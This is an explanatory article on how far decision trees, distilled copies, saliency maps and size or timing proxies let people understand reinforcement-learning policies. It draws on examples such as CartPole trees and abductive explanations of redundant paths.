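# Interpretability evidence for learned policies: what visualisation can and cannot show

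## Learned policies and the ways of displaying them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each time step, it observes the state of the environment, which is the information that describes the current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step just taken. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

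For hard tasks the policy is usually a neural network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) explains that such a network is difficult to inspect directly because it has thousands to millions of parameters that interact in complex, non-linear ways. Researchers have responded with displays that a person can look at, such as small trees of yes/no tests, short programs, and heatmaps laid over a game screen. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers on explaining an agent's behaviour or making it transparent by design. A person who has looked at such a display may still not understand the policy well enough to predict and explain what it does, including in situations not yet seen.

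### Return, and what it leaves out

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. As Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, define it, the process consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each pair of state and action, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. A policy $\pi$ maps states to actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest value of

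$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, \pi(s_t))\right].$$

The sum inside the brackets is the return, the total reward that the policy collects in one run, or episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0 and at most 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, while $\gamma = 1$ makes the return a plain total. Researchers usually report performance as the average return over a batch of episodes.

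The same paper contains an example small enough to work through by hand. Four cells form a square. The coordinate x is 0.5 in the left column and 1.5 in the right column; y is 0.5 in the bottom row and 1.5 in the top row. The agent can move left, right, up or down. The goal is the bottom-right cell, where every action earns a reward of 1, and every action elsewhere earns 0. One optimal policy is:

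*If x ≤ 1, move right; otherwise, move down.*

Suppose the agent starts in the top-left cell, at x = 0.5 and y = 1.5. Since x is at most 1, the test passes and the action is "right", which takes the agent to the top-right cell. Here x is 1.5, so the test fails and the action is "down", which takes the agent to the goal. The test fails there too, so the action is still "down", the agent stays where it is, and each further step gives a reward of 1. From the bottom-left cell, the agent reaches the goal with a single move to the right.

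With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that starts in the goal collects a return of $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. One that starts next to the goal gets there one step later and collects 99, and one that starts in the top-left cell collects 98.01. The average over the four starting cells is about 99. A policy that always moves right never reaches the goal from the top row and averages only 49.75, so return does distinguish a good policy from a bad one.

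Return does not distinguish between good policies that work differently. Kohler and colleagues point out that a different one-test rule is also optimal in this grid: if y ≤ 1, move right; otherwise, move down. From the top-left cell, this rule goes down and then right, while the rule on x goes right and then down. Both take two moves, and their returns are the same from every starting cell. A table of scores would rate the two policies equally, although one responds to the column and the other to the row.

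The same gap exists outside toy problems, where it can do harm. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a critical essay mainly about models trained on labelled data, argues that the demand for interpretation implies that predictions and the scores computed from them do not suffice to characterise a model. He recounts a model of the risk of death from pneumonia that assigned less risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the data, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. For reinforcement learning, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, name goal misalignment among the problems of deep agents and note that it can be difficult to identify.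 One form is reliance on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. Such an agent can earn a full return for as long as the shortcut holds.

### Trees that act, trees that copy, and heatmaps

The rule for the grid is a very small decision tree policy. In such a tree, each internal node tests a state feature ("is feature $i$ at most $v$?"), and each leaf specifies an action. Each state corresponds to exactly one path from the root to a leaf. The depth of the tree is the length of its longest path, so the grid-world tree has depth one. In an oblique tree, each test compares a weighted combination of several features, rather than a single feature, with a threshold, as in $w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n > 0$.

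A decision tree in a published figure may be the policy the agent follows. Topin and colleagues designed their training method, CUSTARD, to produce such trees. It trains a neural network under constraints which guarantee that the network's final behaviour corresponds to a tree. The tree can then replace the network's weights entirely, and Topin and colleagues stress that it represents the learned behaviour exactly. *SPOT* (2025) also optimises policies under the constraint that they be decision trees, and describes the problem as notoriously difficult.

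Other trees are distilled from a network, meaning that the network learns the task first and the tree then learns to imitate its choices. *ReShap* (2026), for example, fits decision trees and simple regression models to a record of every state that a trained policy visited and the action it took there. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns a network into an editable program with oblique tests. In Saulières's count, distilled trees are more common than trees learned directly. Trees appear in 17 of the 34 works that fit a readable substitute to an opaque policy, and in 10 of the 54 works that learn a readable policy directly. Four of those 10 did not aim at interpretability.

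Whether a decision tree copied from a network explains an agent's actions depends on which of the two controls the agent. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distil networks into trees, prune the trees, and run them in the environment to measure their return. If an engineer then deploys such a tree in place of the network, the tree's tests produce the actions. If the network stays in control, the tree is only a description of the network, and may be a good or a bad one.

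*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) introduced a way of making saliency maps by perturbing the input image, and applied it to agents that play Atari games to find out what information they use. A saliency map marks the regions of the game screen to which the network's output is most sensitive at a given moment. The paper draws one map for the policy and another for the network's estimate of future reward. Neither map contains the policy itself, so a person can see that the area around a ball is bright, for example, but cannot read off a rule that turns the ball's position into a move. A map also covers a single time step, whereas a decision tree covers every state. Kohler, Akrour and Preux describe this as the difference between local methods, which explain individual predictions, and global ones, which restrict the whole model to a form that people can inspect.

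### What "interpretable" can mean

Papers often call both acting trees and copied trees "interpretable" without defining the word. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, observe that policy interpretability has no clear definition or metric, so claims about it depend on the definition a researcher chooses. Nine years earlier, Lipton had argued that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should fix a specific definition. Later work on tree policies regularly borrows the three notions of transparency he proposed.

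Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton noted that for trees this could refer to the size of the whole tree or to the length of one path through it, and the size may grow much faster. A full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, yet each decision takes only ten tests, so someone could work out any action by hand without understanding the whole tree. What counts as "reasonable" is a matter of judgement, but human patience varies only so much. Lipton concluded that no class of model is interpretable by nature, and a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

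Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In the grid, "x ≤ 1" means "in the left column". The inputs themselves must be meaningful, which rules out models built on anonymous or heavily engineered features. An oblique test may not meet the requirement even when each of its features is familiar, because a weighted sum of a position and a speed has no everyday name.

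Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but there is no comparable guarantee that training a deep network will work on a new problem. The term's meaning has since shifted somewhat. Topin and colleagues credit small trees with all three of Lipton's properties, but their evidence for algorithmic transparency is that a finished tree can be formally verified. This is useful, but it is a property of the trained tree and doesn't explain how training produced it.

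These notions leave open whether an explanation is true of the system it explains. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes to reach its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Their field is language processing, but the distinction applies to any learned model.

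Jacovi and Goldberg give an invented example of an explanation that helps users without being faithful. A system answers questions and displays a heatmap over the words of the text. The heatmap highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the heatmap than without it, because a sensible-looking picture goes with a correct answer, even though the highlighted words had no part in producing any answer. They conclude that neither people's opinion of an explanation nor their success in using it can measure faithfulness. They add that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verifying like any other, and that faithfulness comes in degrees, since every explanation that simplifies will deviate from the model somewhere.

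They also use a narrower term, fidelity, for how closely a copy's decisions match the original's. Authors do not always distinguish the two ideas. *ReShap* describes its copies as "faithful to the behavior the agent actually exhibits", which is a claim about matching actions. A copy could match every action but use different tests to choose it, just as the rule on x and the rule on y both move right from the bottom-left cell.

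### The argument from display to understanding

Papers on readable policies often pass from the display to a conclusion about understanding in a sentence or two. Topin and colleagues write that sufficiently small tree policies are interpretable "in that people understand the mechanisms by which they work". Ringer and Tokic call their pruned trees "qualitatively transparent" on the ground that a reader can directly observe how the structure changes from one cut to the next, while acknowledging that only user studies could confirm the benefit to people. Neither paper spells out the inference in full. The following reconstruction supplies the steps that it seems to need:

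1. The display is the acting policy, or matches it.
2. A person can trace the display from a state to an action.
3. The tests that the person traces are the reasons for the action.
4. The example on show is typical of what the training method produces.
5. Whoever can trace single actions can predict behaviour over time and in changed conditions.

Therefore, a person who has the display understands the policy.

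The literature states some of these steps explicitly. CUSTARD ensures by construction that the tree matches the policy, whereas the match has to be measured for a copied tree. *SPOT* asserts that a person can trace a tree of limited size, since "one can manually follow the decision path". Topin and colleagues list predicting an agent's behaviour among the uses of tree policies. Papers less often mention whether the example shown is typical, although training involves chance and a figure has room for only one or two trees. A heatmap has no path to trace, so the equivalent requirements are that a person can tell which object the bright region covers and that the network responds to that object.

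Predicting where an agent will end up requires knowing the environment as well as the policy. In the trace from the top-left cell, the tree supplied the actions "right" and "down", but the fact that moving right from that cell leads to the top-right one came from the layout of the grid. A person who knows both the policy and the environment can also answer questions about conditions that never came up in training. Suppose someone moves the goal to the top-left cell and leaves the policy unchanged. The tree does not test for the goal's position, so an agent that starts in any of the other three cells will still travel to the bottom-right corner and stay there, now without reward.

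## Following a path through a decision tree and finding the reason for an action

Reading a policy from a picture is easiest to justify when the tree is small, its features have familiar names, and the agent uses the tree itself to choose actions. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) trained such a tree to balance a pole on a cart and explained it in a few sentences.

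In the CartPole-v1 task, a pole stands on a cart that can move left or right. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the pole's angular velocity (how fast and in which direction it is turning). The agent earns 1 point for every time step that the pole stays up. The episode ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen.

Vos and Verwer's method, Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), trains the tree directly instead of copying a network. The first tree is a single leaf that gives each action the same probability. In every round, the current tree acts in the environment for 10,000 steps, and DTPO estimates the advantage of each action taken, meaning how much better or worse things went than expected. It then tries to find a new tree with a higher value of

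$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\hat{A}_t\right],$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. This value rises when the new tree makes good actions more probable and bad ones less so. A tree cannot change smoothly in the way a network's weights can. DTPO therefore works out how the probabilities at the visited states should change, and fits a fresh tree to the altered probabilities with a standard tree-growing routine. If the value has not improved, it keeps the old tree. A neural network helps to estimate the advantages during training, but the finished policy does not use it.

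The resulting CartPole tree has four leaves. Its first test concerns the direction in which the pole is turning, and the second concerns the side to which the pole leans. The four paths are:

- turning left and leaning left: move left;
- turning right and leaning right: move right;
- turning right and leaning left: move left;
- turning left and leaning right: move right.

Moving the cart to the left pulls the foot of the pole left and accelerates the top to the right. On the first path the pole is falling to the left, so a move to the left pushes it back towards upright. The second path is the mirror image. On the last two paths the pole is already moving back towards upright, and the cart's move speeds it up.

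The action matches the lean on every path, so it is not obvious why the tree also tests which way the pole is turning. Vos and Verwer describe the two branches below the first test as "almost equal", which suggests that their angle thresholds differ slightly. Some invented thresholds show how a small difference can affect the action, with negative angles meaning that the pole leans left. The cart moves left at angles up to 0.02 radians if the pole is turning left, but only up to −0.02 radians if it is turning right. At larger angles, the cart moves right.

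In one state, the cart is at position 0.3 with velocity −0.1, and the pole's angle is −0.08 with angular velocity 0.25. The angular velocity is positive, so the pole is turning right. The angle is below −0.02, so the cart moves left. A few steps later, the pole is almost upright at an angle of −0.01 and is still turning right. The angle is now above −0.02, so the cart moves right, although the pole still leans slightly left. This slows the pole before it swings past upright. If the two thresholds were swapped, the cart would keep pushing the pole beyond upright. The summary "move to the side the pole is on" covers neither case, so readers need the numbers in the tree to know what happens near upright.

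This tree shows things about the policy that the return does not. DTPO's trees, with at most 16 leaves, averaged 493.75 points on CartPole over three training runs, and a neural network trained by a standard method, PPO, averaged 492.62. In a separate comparison of tree sizes, four leaves were enough for a near-optimal return. A reader could not tell from these scores that, on the four paths as Vos and Verwer describe them, the policy never tests the cart's position, even though leaving the screen ends the episode. The paths also show that the policy treats the two directions alike, because swapping left and right gives the same list of paths. An average over many episodes could hide a policy that recovers better from falls to one side.

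### Where reading breaks down

Vos and Verwer also show a tree for CartPoleSwingup, a harder task in which the pole starts hanging below the cart. The reward depends on how upright the pole is and how close the cart is to the centre of the screen. They allowed this tree up to 32 leaves, and it had 29 after they replaced each test whose two branches led to the same action with a single leaf.

The first tests divide the screen by cart position. At or below −0.897, the cart is near the left edge and the policy moves it right, unless the cart is moving left and the pole leans far to the left and is turning further left. In that case, the policy moves the cart left to stop the pole from falling. Above 0.912, the rule is the mirror image. The training method did not force the two sides to match, so looking at the tree revealed something new about this policy. The match is imperfect because the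 thresholds differ slightly, so a cart at −0.90 comes under the left-edge rule, while a cart at 0.90 still counts as central.

Between those thresholds, the tree's action depends on the pole's angle, its angular velocity and the cart's velocity. Vos and Verwer leave this part unanalysed "for brevity", and call the whole tree "possibly too large to interpret exactly". The reward favours the centre of the screen, so the unanalysed part may well make most of the decisions. Someone who wanted to read a near-optimal policy for this task would face a tree at least twice as large, with 64 leaves according to one passage of the paper and 128 or more according to another.

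Even a small tree can be hard to interpret if its features are uninformative. Vos and Verwer chose their environments because the features were informative, and they contrast them with image-based environments, where each feature is a single pixel. A reader could learn very little from a tree for a video game, even if it had only four leaves. They could easily follow a test such as "is the pixel in row 40, column 62 brighter than 0.3?", but would have to find out separately what tends to appear at that spot and whether it is always the same object.

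Oblique tests, which use weighted sums, are also hard to interpret, though a reader who knows some physics can occasionally make sense of one. For instance, the pole's angle plus half its angular velocity is roughly the angle the pole would reach in half a second if it kept turning at the same rate. Once the sum also includes the cart's position and velocity, with weights such as 0.31 and −1.7, that interpretation no longer applies. Some methods put the weighted sums in the leaves instead. Vos and Verwer criticise two earlier kinds of tree policy for this, because a person who reaches the end of a path finds a formula to calculate rather than an action.

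Leaves may also contain probabilities. If a leaf gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, the agent may act differently on two visits to the same state, so the path to the leaf does not determine its action. DTPO trains trees of this kind, then rounds each leaf to its most probable action. Rounding can change a policy considerably, because a leaf split 51 to 49 will then always pick the same action. DTPO therefore tests a rounded copy every ten iterations and returns the rounded tree that performed best. The risk is greater for "soft" trees, which send each state down several branches at once and blend the results. Vos and Verwer note that such trees usually perform significantly worse after conversion to ordinary yes/no tests. A figure of the converted tree shows a different policy from the one that training optimised.

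### Paths that are longer than their reasons

Even when none of these obstacles applies and a person correctly traces the path from a state to an action, the tests on that path may not be the reason for the action. This can happen in a tree with just two tests.

A decision tree controls a car that should brake if there is an obstacle or a red light. The tree first tests for an obstacle, and the car brakes if there is one. Otherwise, the tree tests for a red light, and the car brakes if the light is red and drives on if it is not. When the road is clear and the light is red, the path to "brake" contains two test results, "no obstacle" and "red light". The red light alone was enough to make the car brake. The absence of an obstacle did not contribute, because the car would also have braked with an obstacle in the road.

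Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, make this precise with the notion of an abductive explanation. This is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. Their trees are classifiers, which assign a label to each input, but the definition carries over to a policy once an action takes the place of the label. Let $s$ be the current state and $X$ a set of features. The values of the features in $X$ are sufficient for the action $\pi(s)$ if, for every possible state $x$,

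$$\Big(x_i = s_i \ \text{ for all } i \in X\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(x) = \pi(s).$$

A sufficient set of features is an abductive explanation if removing any feature would make it insufficient. The set containing the clear road and the red light is sufficient but not minimal, because the red light alone is sufficient. The empty set is not sufficient, because the car does not always brake. The red light is therefore the only abductive explanation.

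A path can omit a reason as well as include something unnecessary. When there is an obstacle and the light is also red, the path ends after the first test and includes only the obstacle. The red light would have been enough by itself to determine the action, so the state has two abductive explanations. If an engineer rebuilt the tree to test the light first, the car would behave the same in every situation, but the path for this state would include only the light. The order of the tests affects the path but not which feature values are sufficient.

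The number of unnecessary tests grows with the number of conditions. Suppose the car should brake for any of $n$ hazards. Whichever hazard a tree tests first, "yes" leads to "brake", and "no" leaves the same problem with one hazard fewer, so the tree must be a chain. On its longest path to "brake", the first $n-1$ hazards are absent and the last is present, so the path has $n$ tests although the last one alone suffices. With 20 hazards, 19 of the 20 tests are unnecessary. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens for any tree that represents such a rule correctly, including the smallest possible one, so a better training algorithm cannot remove the redundancy.

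Vos and Verwer's larger tree appears to contain a case of this. Near the left edge of the screen, their rule is to move right if the cart is moving right, the pole does not lean far to the left, or the pole is turning right. This is the braking rule with three conditions. If their description is exact, at least one path in that region must include all three tests, even though one of them, together with the cart's position, would be enough to determine the action. The clean-up step that brought the tree down to 29 does not remove the extra tests, because it removes a test only when both answers lead to the same action, and no test in the braking tree is of that kind.

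With the invented thresholds, two of the CartPole tree's four paths include an unnecessary test. The state traced earlier follows one of them, where the pole is turning right and its angle is at most −0.02. The angle alone is enough, because at −0.02 or below the cart moves left whichever way the pole turns. The mirror-image path, for a pole turning left at an angle above 0.02, also needs only the angle. The other two paths need both tests. For example, the cart moves left if the pole is turning left and its angle is at most 0.02, but at an angle of 0 it would move right if the pole were turning right. If the pole is turning left and its angle is exactly −0.08, that angle alone determines the action, although the path's condition, "at most 0.02", does not. Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations built from the values in one state from explanations built from the tests on a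 path, and their measurements of redundancy concern the latter.

### How a program finds the reason

A simple procedure removes the unnecessary tests. It starts with all the features on the path fixed at their current values, then lets them take any value, one feature at a time. After each change, it checks whether any path to a different action has become possible. If so, it fixes the feature again; otherwise, it drops the feature for good.

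On the clear road with the red light, the program first releases the obstacle. The only path to "drive on" requires the light not to be red, so that path remains impossible, and the program drops the obstacle. It then releases the light. The path to "drive on" becomes possible, so the program keeps the light, and the result is the red light alone.

Izza and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a published tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. One of its paths has five tests: the centre is not X, the top left is not X, the bottom right is X, the bottom left is not X, and the top right is X. Three other paths lead to the opposite answer. The first conflicts with the five-test path only at the bottom right, which it requires not to be X. The second conflicts only at the top right. The third conflicts at the top left and the top right, so the top-right test is enough to rule it out. The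 bottom right and the top right are therefore enough to determine the answer, and the other three tests are unnecessary.

Explaining one path this way takes time at most proportional to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of features. Explaining all paths takes polynomial time, which in practice stays manageable for large trees. The procedure guarantees an explanation with no redundant features, but a different explanation might have fewer features. Finding the one with the fewest is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

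### Redundancy in learned and published trees

To find out how common unnecessary tests are, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs: Interpretable AI (IAI), which is designed to produce interpretable trees, and Incremental Tree Induction (ITI). They limited IAI's trees to a depth of 6 and used pruning to keep ITI's trees shallow. They counted a path as redundant if at least one of its features was unnecessary.

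| Average unless stated | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant paths | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Share of possible inputs that follow a redundant path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Highest such share in any tree | 89% | 98% |
| Time to train a tree | 70 s | 0.1 s |
| Time to remove the redundancy from a tree | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

The share of redundant paths varies widely between datasets. The paper lists 30 of the IAI trees, with between 2 and 64 paths each and 822 in total. In the tree for a dataset on cars, 86% of the 22 paths were redundant, while a tree for handwritten digits had no redundant paths among its 61. Izza and colleagues call the time needed to remove redundancy negligible, which is fair in absolute terms, although for ITI it took longer on average than training the tree.

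Optimising a tree for sparsity did not solve the problem. Four of the published trees that Izza and colleagues examined, including the tic-tac-toe tree, were produced by OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for the best trade-off between accuracy and size. These trees had only five to nine paths, yet between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant. As the braking example suggests, a tree can be as small as possible and still have paths that are longer than necessary.

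Izza and colleagues also checked 24 trees that textbooks, surveys and other papers use as illustrations. Every tree had at least one redundant path, and the proportion of redundant paths ranged from 11% to 80%. Five of the trees have the same counts as the braking tree, with three paths, one of which is redundant and has one unnecessary feature out of two. People have presumably looked at such diagrams many times without noticing the redundancy, or without considering it a problem.

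In deep trees, a path can be much longer than its explanation. One ITI tree for thyroid data was 48 levels deep, and a path of 40 tests in it had explanations of only five or six features. Part of that reduction occurs because ITI's trees often test the same feature several times on one path, while an explanation mentions each feature only once.

These percentages do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because all the trees were classifiers. The coverage figures also give every combination of feature values equal weight. An agent visits some states often and others never, so a redundant path that covers 20% of possible inputs could account for nearly all of an agent's decisions or for none. The proof about rules of the form "any of $n$ conditions", however, applies to policies too, and such rules are probably common when an agent has several independent reasons for the same action.

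### Whether trees are intrinsically interpretable

Researchers often describe decision trees as intrinsically interpretable, meaning that the model serves as its own explanation. For any single decision, the explanation is supposed to be the path through the tree. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) lists intrinsic interpretability among three myths of explainable AI. He argues that an interpretable model should give explanations with nothing superfluous in them, and that paths in trees can contain any amount of superfluous material. In his survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), he calls the belief that trees are interpretable a misconception.

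The conclusion follows if interpretability means succinctness. Marques-Silva acknowledges that this definition is a choice, made because the word has no rigorous definition. It will not persuade someone who starts from Lipton's simulatability, which requires only that a person can work through the model's calculations by hand. A redundant path is still correct, because the tree always produces the stated action when all the path's tests hold. A person who checks for an obstacle, finds none, checks the light and predicts that the car will brake has predicted correctly and made at most one unnecessary check.

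The path also remains an accurate record of what the program did, which was to test for an obstacle before testing the light. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, it is a faithful explanation because it reflects the steps by which the model reached its output. An abductive explanation instead identifies which facts about the situation were enough to guarantee the action. People who ask why a car braked usually want those facts, though an engineer looking for a fault in the software may well want the path.

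Redundant conditions can do harm when a reader uses them to infer what would have happened otherwise. Someone who reads "no obstacle and a red light" might infer that the car would not have braked if there had been an obstacle. Izza and colleagues discuss a published tree that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, the path includes a test on juvenile crimes, but the prediction would be the same with or without them. A defendant who received that path as an explanation could waste effort contesting a fact that made no difference. Izza and colleagues also warn that unnecessary conditions could distract a physician from the symptoms that matter.

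Izza and colleagues give the other reply, that a program can do the shortening. They conclude that trees count as interpretable because a program can compute rigorous explanations for them efficiently, not because their paths are short. This is still an advantage over other models. According to Marques-Silva's survey, computing a single abductive explanation is intractable in general for random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, and explanations for medium-sized and large neural networks have been a challenge since 2019. But accepting this reply means giving up part of the original claim. If readers need a program to tell them which tests on a path matter, they cannot get the reason from the picture alone. In a tree as small as the braking example, they can work it out by eye by comparing one path with the others. In a tree with 29 leaves, they would have to check each path against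 every path that ends in the other action.

Abductive explanations are also not always easy to read. Marques-Silva accepts that some are too large for people to understand. Some paths in Izza and colleagues' deep trees had no explanation with fewer than 11 features. Marques-Silva also describes work on approximate explanations, which use fewer features but allow a small probability that the output will differ.

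The definition requires the action to stay the same for every combination of the remaining features, including combinations that never occur. Suppose a car's policy brakes at a red light unless the green light is on at the same time. By the strict definition, the reason for braking is that the red light is on and the green light is off. On a road where the two never light up together, most people would say that the red light was reason enough. Marques-Silva notes this criticism of the definition and points to a proposed remedy, in which a program first infers which inputs are realistic and then considers only those. Restricting the inputs can only make more tests unnecessary, so by that standard the measured redundancy is, if anything, too low. But the shorter reason depends on the restriction. If a faulty signal showed red and green together, the car would drive on, and a reader given only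 the shorter reason would not have known that the green light mattered.

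## Measuring readability by size, running time and verification time

To find out which training method produces more readable policies, researchers have to compare a great many policies. They therefore usually replace human readers with a proxy, a quantity that a computer can measure and that should rise or fall with readability. In their 2025 evaluation of distilled policies, Kohler and colleagues point out that user studies take time, need varied participants and raise ethical questions. The results of such studies also hold only for one group of users, one application and one definition of interpretability. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) add that participants who assess policies written as programs must understand programming as well as the task.

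### Calling a policy interpretable because it is a tree

The simplest proxy for readability is the type of model. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, study an agent that must reach a goal in as few steps as possible while avoiding $k$ rectangular obstacles in $d$ dimensions. They prove that there is always an optimal policy that is a decision tree with depth at most a constant times $\log k + 2^d$.

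In two dimensions, the construction extends every edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and adds two lines through the goal. The lines divide the maze into cells. At least one shortest route runs from the agent to a corner of its cell, and then from corner to corner to the goal, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can solve the maze for the corners alone. The tree first finds the agent's cell by binary search, halving the remaining columns or rows with each test. It then compares up to four routes, one through each corner of the cell. The length of each route is the agent's distance to the corner plus the corner's stored distance from the goal.

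The claim in the paper's title depends on how Mansour and colleagues define an interpretable policy. They define it as a decision tree with a linear function of the state at each inner node, and measure its complexity by its depth. Kohler and colleagues list the paper among those that claim interpretability without evaluating it, and ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable. This criticism is slightly harsh, because limiting the depth does limit the work of finding one action. The final comparisons also have an everyday meaning, because they test whether the route through one corner is shorter than the route through another.

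But depth doesn't measure the size of the whole tree. A maze with 100 obstacles can have 201 vertical and 201 horizontal lines, which divide it into 202 columns and 202 rows, or 40,804 cells. Sixteen tests are enough to find the agent's cell, so a person could follow any one path, but they would never finish reading the whole tree. They also couldn't confirm the stored distances from the tree alone, because those come from a separate calculation.

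The number of nodes or leaves is a better proxy for readability than the type of model. Using it assumes that smaller trees are more interpretable, as Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019) state openly in *Conservative Q-Improvement*. Their training method adds a test only when the expected gain in reward is large enough. On a robot navigation task, it produced trees with about a tenth as many nodes as an earlier method, and a higher average reward. They support the assumption with a 1987 argument that people cannot comprehend huge trees, the trouble chess experts had with an early program that used a complex tree as its explanation, and psychological evidence that people prefer simpler explanations. The first two are reasons to avoid enormous trees, but they don't establish that a tree with 20 nodes is easier to understand than one with 30. The third is about which explanations people prefer,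 which is closer to plausibility than to understanding.

A count also does not reflect the shape of the tree. With 16 leaves, a balanced tree uses four tests to choose each action, while a chain may use 15. Kohler and colleagues object to node counts on similar grounds.

### Running time and bytes

Kohler and colleagues propose two proxies for readability. They use the time a policy takes to compute one action to estimate the effort of working out that action by hand, and the policy's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. These match the two versions of simulatability that Lipton described for trees, which are following one path and reading the whole model.

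The study distilled networks trained by other researchers into four classes of policy: linear policies, which pick an action by comparing weighted sums of the features; ordinary decision trees; oblique trees; and small neural networks. Each kind of tree came in five sizes and the networks in four, giving 15 variants including the linear policies. Repeated runs of several imitation algorithms produced about 40,000 policies. About 35,000 were for eight classic control tasks such as CartPole, 5,000 for four simulated robots, and 400 for four Atari games in which the policy received data about objects rather than pixels.

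A program's running time depends partly on its implementation. Software libraries can multiply whole arrays of numbers at once, so a large network may run almost as fast as a small one. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python that performs simple operations one at a time, and run all the policies on the same processors. Without unfolding, policies of the same class almost always scored similarly, even when they had very different numbers of parameters.

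They print one unfolded policy, for a task called MountainCar. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. From the position $p$ and the velocity $v$, the policy computes three scores and takes the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{do nothing:}\quad & -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63\\
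\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

Near the bottom of the valley, at $p = -0.5$, a car moving right at $v = 0.02$ gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. Around this point, the policy roughly pushes the car the way it is already going. Someone who notices this understands the policy better than someone who has correctly worked out a hundred actions, but neither proxy measures whether such a summary exists.

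Trees were more interpretable than networks when measured by time, but when measured by size, a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The two measures can give different rankings because a tree runs only some of its tests for each action. For example, a balanced tree with 128 leaves contains 127 tests but needs only seven comparisons to reach an action. A network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of four units and four outputs has only 64 weights, excluding constants, but uses all of them for every action.

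Kohler and colleagues then looked for the policy class with the best trade-off between interpretability and return. On both proxies, networks did best in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and trees did best in the video game Pong. In LunarLander, policies could become more interpretable up to a point without losing return. In Pong, only policies above a certain level of interpretability solved the game, possibly because simpler policies generalise better. No distilled policy solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 numbers, compared with 20 for Pong. This is weak evidence that Seaquest has no readable solution, because the experiment had only 400 policies for all four Atari games and no tree setting above 128 nodes.

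The number of state features was also the best predictor of a policy's scores. In a statistical model that predicted the scores from properties of the task, it accounted for 81% of the total importance for running time and 36% for size. Part of this must come from how the scores are measured, because a linear policy or a network multiplies every feature by a weight, so extra features add operations even if they don't change the action.

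### Whether the proxies agree with readers

To validate the proxies, Kohler and colleagues compare their results with earlier user studies rather than running a new one. They cite studies that found trees easier to understand than equation-based models, and another in which people rated models of the same class differently depending on size. Several of the cited works concern classifiers, including models for medicine and for predicting protein function, and their participants were not trying to follow an agent through an episode.

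The comparison with the user studies is also less independent than it looks, because one reason Kohler and colleagues give for unfolding is that the scores would contradict those studies without it. Agreement after unfolding therefore partly reflects how they chose the measure. They also counted it as a success when size favoured networks over trees, because Lipton had argued that a compact network can be more transparent than a deep tree. If a better score for either class confirms the method, the comparison between trees and networks cannot count against it. A stronger test would give people a sample of the 40,000 policies and check whether time or size predicts how quickly and accurately they work out the actions.

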